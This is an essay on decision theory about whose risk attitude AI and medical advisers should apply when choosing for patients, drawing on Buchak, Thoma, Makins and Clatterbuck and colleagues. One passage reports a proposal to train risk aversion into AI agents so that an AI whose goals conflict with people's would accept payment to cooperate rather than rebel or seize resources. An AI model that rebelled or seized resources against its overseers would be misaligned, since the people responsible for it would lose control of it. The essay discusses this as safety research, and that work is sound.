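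Intuitions differ about whose risk attitude should guide a choice made for someone else. Buchak finds it intuitive that we should defer to another person's risk attitude when we know it. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves. Thoma surveys both views and finds no agreement in the literature and no conclusive argument for any position. Ordinary practice doesn't settle the question either. A meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which Thoma cites, found that people's choices for others have little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. Choosing for someone else makes people more cautious in some settings and bolder in others.

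### The patient's own attitude

Clatterbuck and colleagues call an AI that copies its user's risk attitude a *proxy agent*. They compare it to an attorney or a personal assistant, whose actions other people treat as the client's own. An assistant that writes someone's emails and arranges her meetings represents her badly if its attitude to risk is very different from hers.

Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that doctors should defer to patients' attitudes to risk. Doctors already defer to patients about how good or bad each outcome would be, and he gives two reasons for this. Respect for a patient's autonomy means choosing for her roughly as she would choose for herself. Concern for her well-being also supports deference, because her preferences either determine what is good for her or are good evidence of it. Both reasons apply to risk as well, since her attitude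 to risk helps determine what she would choose, and she has preferences about the risks she runs as well as about outcomes. Makins cites numerous studies in which doctors' own risk attitudes affected their clinical decisions, so deferring to patients would change current practice.

The difficulty comes from Buchak's account of r. If r is only a way of pursuing ends, an adviser could pursue the same ends differently. Thoma imagines a choice between losing two years of life for certain and a 10% chance of losing eighteen. A cautious patient would accept the certain loss, but her doctor takes the gamble for her and she loses no years. If her risk attitude concerns only means, she has lost nothing she values. Thoma compares such an attitude to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical heads of lettuce, which someone shopping for him need not copy.

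If Stefánsson and Bradley are right that people value chances for their own sake, the doctor did deprive the patient of something, and every argument for deferring to her values also applies to her risk attitude. Buchak instead interprets the risk function r as a third attitude, separate from belief and desire. Those arguments then don't automatically cover r, so deference to it is harder to defend.

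A defender of deference can answer that a risk function matters more than a shopping habit, because it determines whether the patient gets a certain partial recovery or a 60% chance of none. Her ends alone do not rank those options in advance, so the doctor in Thoma's case can claim only in hindsight to have served them equally well. But it does not follow that the adviser must use *her* function. Thoma reports that Jacob Nebel and Buchak think it indeterminate which of two gambles is better for a person when reasonable risk attitudes rank them differently. An adviser with a different but reasonable attitude would not then be acting against her good.

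The case for using the person's own risk function therefore has to rest on autonomy. Dylan Murray and Buchak compare a person's risk attitude to a resolution about how to weigh better and worse chances. Thoma doubts that such a resolution binds anyone else. People may be under some pressure to keep their own resolutions, but a cautious person might be glad to have a more daring agent act for her.

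Makins replies that doctors should defer to the risk attitude a patient endorses on reflection. He describes one man who always plays safe with his health and wishes he did not, and another who habitually gambles with his health and considers himself foolhardy. It would be a mistake to copy either man's attitude. Deferring to the endorsed attitude works even if r is not a desire, because people can have desires about their risk attitudes.

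The advice for the patient in the table depends on which risk attitude she would endorse. She should have the safe treatment if she stands by r(p) = p², and the risky one if she wishes she were bolder and would endorse r(p) = pᵏ with k below about 1.5. Her past choices reveal the attitude she has, which may differ from the one she endorses, so an adviser has to ask. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an AI agent could tell the user that the result had a 20% chance of happening and ask whether to keep making decisions of that kind. An answer given just after a loss may express disappointment more than a settled view, so the agent should also ask after good results.

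### Her caution as an error

Makins leaves open whether doctors should defer to an irrational risk attitude. Those who think that rational choice requires expected utility use a measured risk function to correct estimates of the patient's utilities, and then discard the function.

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method of this kind in 2001. They kept expected utility as the rule for giving advice but dropped the assumption that people follow it when they answer an analyst's questions. When an analyst asks how many winning tickets would make a lottery for full recovery as good as a certain partial recovery, they suppose that the person takes partial recovery as her starting point. Full recovery then counts as a gain and no recovery as a loss. If she names a chance p, her corrected utility for partial recovery is

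u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p)],

where w⁺ and w⁻ are Tversky and Kahneman's average weighting curves for gains and losses, and 2.25 is their estimate of how much more heavily losses count. The patient names 50 tickets. Since w⁺(0.5) is about 0.42 and w⁻(0.5) about 0.45, her corrected utility is 0.29. An uncorrected analyst would have recorded 0.5.

The correction brings the figure to 0.29, close to her true utility of 0.25, although it uses average curves instead of her own. With an AI forecast of 0.4, it also reverses the advice. Without the correction, the analyst's two errors cancel and he recommends the safe treatment, as she would prefer. After correcting, he recommends the risky treatment because 0.4 is more than 0.29, even though she would refuse the same gamble if it came as a lottery with 40 winning tickets in 100.

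Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker had good reason to suspect that departures from expected utility are errors. Different ways of eliciting utilities should agree under expected utility but don't, and in their experiment the corrections removed the discrepancy between two standard methods. People who depart from expected utility can also refuse free information or abandon their plans. The effect of time pressure on insensitivity also suggests that r partly measures difficulty in handling numbers.

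Health economists often apply the same standard without measuring anyone's risk attitude. Thoma points out that they usually measure quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length and quality of life, with questions that involve no risk. When they choose the policy with the highest average, they are risk-neutral on everyone's behalf. In Thoma's example, they would take the gamble because it loses 1.8 years on average, while the alternative loses two years for certain. A patient with r(p) = p² would consider the gamble as bad as a certain loss of 3.4 years.

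The economist Glenn Harrison and his co-authors count probability weighting as part of what people want. In 2016 Harrison and Jia Min Ng estimated people's risk preferences from choices between lotteries, allowing for probability weighting, and used the estimates to judge the same people's insurance decisions. Many of these decisions made people worse off by their own measured preferences. Harrison and Ng treated the failure to act on a risk attitude as a mistake, but not the attitude itself. For the patient, their approach gives 0.16 and the safe treatment. Harrison and Don Ross, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, say the standard view in welfare economics is that assessments should recognise that people do not maximise expected utility. Harrison and Ross attribute this view mainly to worries about paternalism.

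Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued more generally in 2016 that corrections like these assume a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that faulty psychology distorts. They found no psychological grounds for believing in this inner agent. Even without lapses of attention, memory and calculation, a person's preferences need not satisfy expected utility. The patient could calculate perfectly and still want the certain recovery. Daniel Hausman replied the same year that correcting someone's choices requires no inner agent, only evidence about what would be better for her. That is a fair answer, but it means that an adviser needs some reason to think the patient's caution is bad for her, beyond its departure from expected utility.

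One kind of evidence is whether people regard their departures as mistakes once they see them. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against the principle that Allais's choices violate, and most who had violated it continued to do so. In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more willingness to revise. They asked people which principles they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then showed them where their choices of lotteries conflicted with those principles, and many revised their choices to fit.

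An AI adviser could run the same check with each patient. Suppose a patient has said that partial recovery is as good as an even chance of full recovery. She is then offered a coin flip that gives her full recovery on heads, and she must choose in advance whether tails gives her partial recovery or another even chance of full recovery. Expected utility requires her to be indifferent. With r(p) = p², she prefers the second coin flip, because it makes the whole plan worth 0.56 instead of 0.44. The AI can explain the conflict and let her decide whether to change either answer. Her caution was an error by her own standards if she changes an answer, but not if she keeps both. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommended their formula only for cases in which an analyst cannot discuss inconsistencies with the person.

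### Settings and limits chosen by developers

A developer can also fix the attitude and sell the AI as a product, which Clatterbuck and colleagues call an *off-the-shelf tool*. They also describe several mixtures of the proxy and the tool. A proxy can have limits that exclude unreasonable attitudes, or it can start from a default attitude and move partway towards the user's. A developer can offer a menu of fixed settings, or use one setting for restaurant bookings and a more cautious one for finance.

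They model the menu on the choice of funds in a retirement plan. An investment firm's guide compared portfolios using market data from 1970 to 2014. The conservative one would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000 and never lost more than 14%, while the aggressive one would have produced about $892,000 and lost up to 44%. Investors can choose sensibly between these without knowing any decision theory. Developers could publish similar records for AI agents, such as how often each version of a travel assistant misses flights and how long its users wait in airports.

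A menu of settings fits people only roughly. Suppose a medical AI offers a neutral setting, r(p) = p, and a cautious one, r(p) = p³. For forecasts between 0.25 and 0.5, the neutral setting recommends risky treatments that the patient with r(p) = p² would refuse. For forecasts between 0.5 and 0.63, the cautious setting rejects treatments that she would accept. A proxy would match her choices in both ranges if the adviser has measured her r correctly.

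The best reason for developers to limit the attitudes users can set is that risks often fall on other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of someone who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the limit, whose self-driving car should not learn to do the same. A cautious user's attitude can also endanger others. If a user is terrified of being late, the car might speed because that gives the best chance of arriving on time.

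Medicine has similar cases, such as a patient who remains infectious if the risky treatment fails. If her r(p) = √p, she would choose that treatment even if the AI put its chance of success at 0.1, because r(0.1) is 0.32 and partial recovery is worth only 0.25. She would then have a 90% chance of continuing to expose people who had no say in the decision. Makins's arguments from autonomy and well-being support deferring to her about the risks she bears herself, but not about the risks to those people.

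Developers' second reason is their responsibility for what AI agents do. In 2024, Clatterbuck and colleagues did not expect AI agents to be accountable for their own actions any time soon, so the people who design, supervise and use them have to answer for what they do. Leaving the decision to the user may not reduce the blame that developers deserve. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged only the test driver, although Uber had disabled an automatic braking system and the chair of the federal safety board criticised the company's safety culture.

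Bovens thinks that a decision-maker who will feel responsible for a bad outcome may refuse to let it happen "on my watch". On this view, developers may make their agents more cautious than their users are. Thoma objects that if the choice belongs to the decision-maker, it is unclear why extra caution should be reasonable but extra boldness should not. Bovens's argument also gives the AI itself no such discretion if the AI cannot be accountable, so it does not justify applying to a patient an attitude that the model acquired by accident in training.

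These arguments do not apply to the case in the table, where only the patient bears the risk. A developer that overrides her there is acting paternalistically, and its own interests may bias it. Patients harmed by a risky treatment can complain or sue, but those who would have recovered by taking one rarely find out. A developer that cares about its reputation will therefore tend to choose a setting that is too cautious for many of its users. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that a few companies would in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Developers can respond by setting limits only where others are at risk or the user's attitude is extreme, and otherwise letting users choose from settings with published records.

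Recent proposals to train risk aversion into AI agents aim instead to protect people from the agents. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* describes an argument by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026) about an AI whose goals conflict with ours. If it cared about resources in a risk-neutral way, we could not afford to pay it enough to cooperate rather than rebel. If it were highly averse to risk, a modest but reliable payment would be enough. They recommend a form of aversion in which the utility of x dollars is −e^(−αx), and the paper's experiments use α = 0.01. An agent with this utility function would prefer a certain $70 to an even chance of any prize, however large. A risk-neutral agent would demand more than $500 billion to give up an even chance of seizing a trillion dollars.

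This attitude concerns the AI's own resources, so in principle an agent could have it and still apply each patient's own r. In practice, the training can influence other decisions too. It had a strong effect on decisions about computing time in two of the four models tested, and a weaker effect on decisions about lives saved and a user's money. One model became too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of aversion. The training text may encourage this spread because it describes the agent as averse to risk with the "resources under my control", which could include a client's savings account. An agent that applied the formula to those savings would choose a certain $70 over an even chance of $1 million. A developer who adopts the proposal should test separately how the agent handles its own resources and those of its users.

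### When nobody knows the person's attitude

AI agents will often act for people whose risk attitudes nobody has measured. In 2017, Buchak proposed a default called the *Risk Principle*. If we know a person's risk attitude, we should use it. Otherwise, we should choose as if they had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Buchak considers some rational attitudes unreasonable, so the default excludes extreme caution. In her example, a driver finds that the seatbelts in the back of his car are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but he can stop to fix the belts without permission, even if this makes them late and it turns out that they would all have preferred to go.

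For the treatment, the principle recommends the safe option whenever the most cautious reasonable attitude is at least about as cautious as r(p) = p^1.5. Buchak did not at first justify the principle's asymmetry in favor of caution, which matters more here than exactly which attitudes are reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to bad outcomes but not the harm of depriving them of good ones. They compare the choice to one between two tuberculosis tests, one that misses more sick people and one that leads to more healthy people being treated. Deciding which error is worse requires an attitude to risk, so a developer who assumes that losses matter more has already assumed caution.

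Suppose the AI forecasts a 0.4 chance that the risky treatment will bring full recovery, which is like holding 40 winning tickets out of 100. A risk-neutral patient finds the safe treatment as good as 25 tickets, so a cautious default loses her 15. A patient with r(p) = p² finds it as good as 50, so a bold default loses her 10. With r(p) = p³, she loses 23. If most patients with unknown attitudes are only slightly cautious, Buchak's cautious default does more harm than it prevents, at least if a ticket counts the same for everyone. Buchak could answer that the size of the loss is not the issue, because the risk-neutral patient has no right to complain that someone was careful with her health. But that patient might well complain that she was denied a 40% chance of full recovery without being asked.

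More recently, according to Thoma, Buchak has suggested a justification based on treating a risky choice for another person as dividing benefits among that person's possible future selves. The risky treatment gives 40 of every 100 possible selves a full recovery and the other 60 nothing, while the safe one gives all of them a partial recovery. Concern for the worst off then favours the safe treatment. In the abstract of a talk, Buchak (2026) describes a single principle, built on this connection, for both people whose attitudes we know and people whose attitudes we don't. Thoma objects to the earlier version that if fairness among possible selves justifies caution, it is not clear why fairness should stop mattering once we learn that the patient likes risk.

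Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, defends bolder choices in some cases, mainly when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. As Thoma explains the argument, a risky choice can be permissible if it gives someone a chance of reaching a minimally decent life. Suppose partial recovery would leave the patient below that level and the AI's forecast is only 0.2. The risky treatment then has lower expected utility than the safe one, but on Hecht's view the doctor may still choose it. Thoma also cites Jonker, who argues that vulnerability instead gives especially strong reasons for caution.

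How often the decision-maker faces the choice may matter too. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (Zhou 2026), a thesis on medical uses of AI, argues for deferring to patients' attitudes when they are known. When they are not, the rule depends on how often the decision is made. For rare decisions, someone acting for a few people may use any permissible attitude, but someone acting for many must avoid risk. For frequent decisions, the decision-maker must maximise expected utility, so an AI that advises patients every day would recommend the risky treatment at 0.4. But each patient may face the decision only once, so the rule depends on whether the AI's or the patient's series of choices counts. The same problem of scope arose with packages of bets.

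An adviser who can talk to the patient rarely needs a default. He can ask her whether she would give up a certain partial recovery for a lottery with 40 winning tickets in 100. If she cannot answer, perhaps because she is unconscious, Thoma's version of deference allows a best guess after reasonable efforts to learn her attitude, and data on other people can inform that guess. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, 13% to 29% risk neutral and 6% to 15% risk seeking. Those choices involved money, and people may be more cautious about their health. Even so, a best guess from such data would be moderately cautious, whereas Buchak's rule would choose as if she were the most cautious reasonable patient.

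Neither method works for people who do not yet exist. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen objects to the claim, based on the cautious default, that decisions mainly affecting future people require a risk-avoidant attitude. That claim would make preventing human extinction less desirable, because humanity's survival also carries large risks.

### Ambiguity as evidence or preference

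Ambiguity needs separate discussion because it depends directly on the AI's evidence. Suppose the forecast of 0.4 comes from the records of ten patients, and the AI reports a range of 0.2 to 0.6. To set risk aside, suppose this patient maximises expected utility when the odds are known. By the formula of Gajdos and colleagues, the risky treatment is worth 0.4 − 0.2ε to her, where ε is her aversion to imprecision. She should take it unless ε is above 0.75.

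The AI has a claim to set the attitude if the person's reluctance is a response to the evidence. A patient may avoid a new treatment because she has heard nothing about it and suspects that it doesn't work. Someone offered a bet on an urn may suspect that the person offering it knows what is inside. The AI can judge from the records whether these beliefs about the odds are justified. If reluctance consisted only of such beliefs, the AI's probabilities should replace them along with the person's other beliefs, and the adviser should set ε to zero.

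But two people can read the same ten records, accept the same range and still disagree about the treatment, because the records don't determine how much expected benefit a person should give up to avoid relying on so little evidence. The students Baillon and colleagues tested seem to have had a preference about this, since their beliefs did not explain how they treated ranges on which the experts agreed.

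The AI therefore has the better claim to set the width of the range, and the person to set ε. An adviser can check whether a patient's reluctance comes from her ε or from doubt about the AI's report by showing her the report and asking for her own best estimate. If she says 0.4, in line with the report, and still declines the treatment, her reluctance is a preference about how to act on thin evidence. If she says 0.2, she does not believe the report, and the adviser should find out why before replacing her estimate with the AI's.

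Some theorists would remove ε as well. Epstein regards some apparent ambiguity aversion as a failure to multiply probabilities, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein call Ellsberg's choices a mistake. On their view the treatment is worth 0.4, and the patient should take it. As with risk, she can look at the consequences of her attitude to ambiguity, including that she might refuse free information, and decide whether to keep that attitude.

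A developer can set ε without meaning to. An AI that reports only the midpoint of its range in effect sets ε to 0 for every patient, and one that reports only the low end sets it to 1. Giving the patient the range leaves the choice of ε to her.

When her ε is unknown, one option is to extend Buchak's cautious default to ambiguity. Thoma mentions a view that does this by treating ambiguity aversion as another kind of risk aversion and applying the Risk Principle to it. If full aversion counts as reasonable, the new treatment is worth 0.2 and the default recommends the safe one. But applying this default to every patient has a drawback that caution about known risks does not. Nobody outside a trial would take the new treatment, so the AI would have only ten records to learn from, and the range that justified the caution would stay as wide as before.
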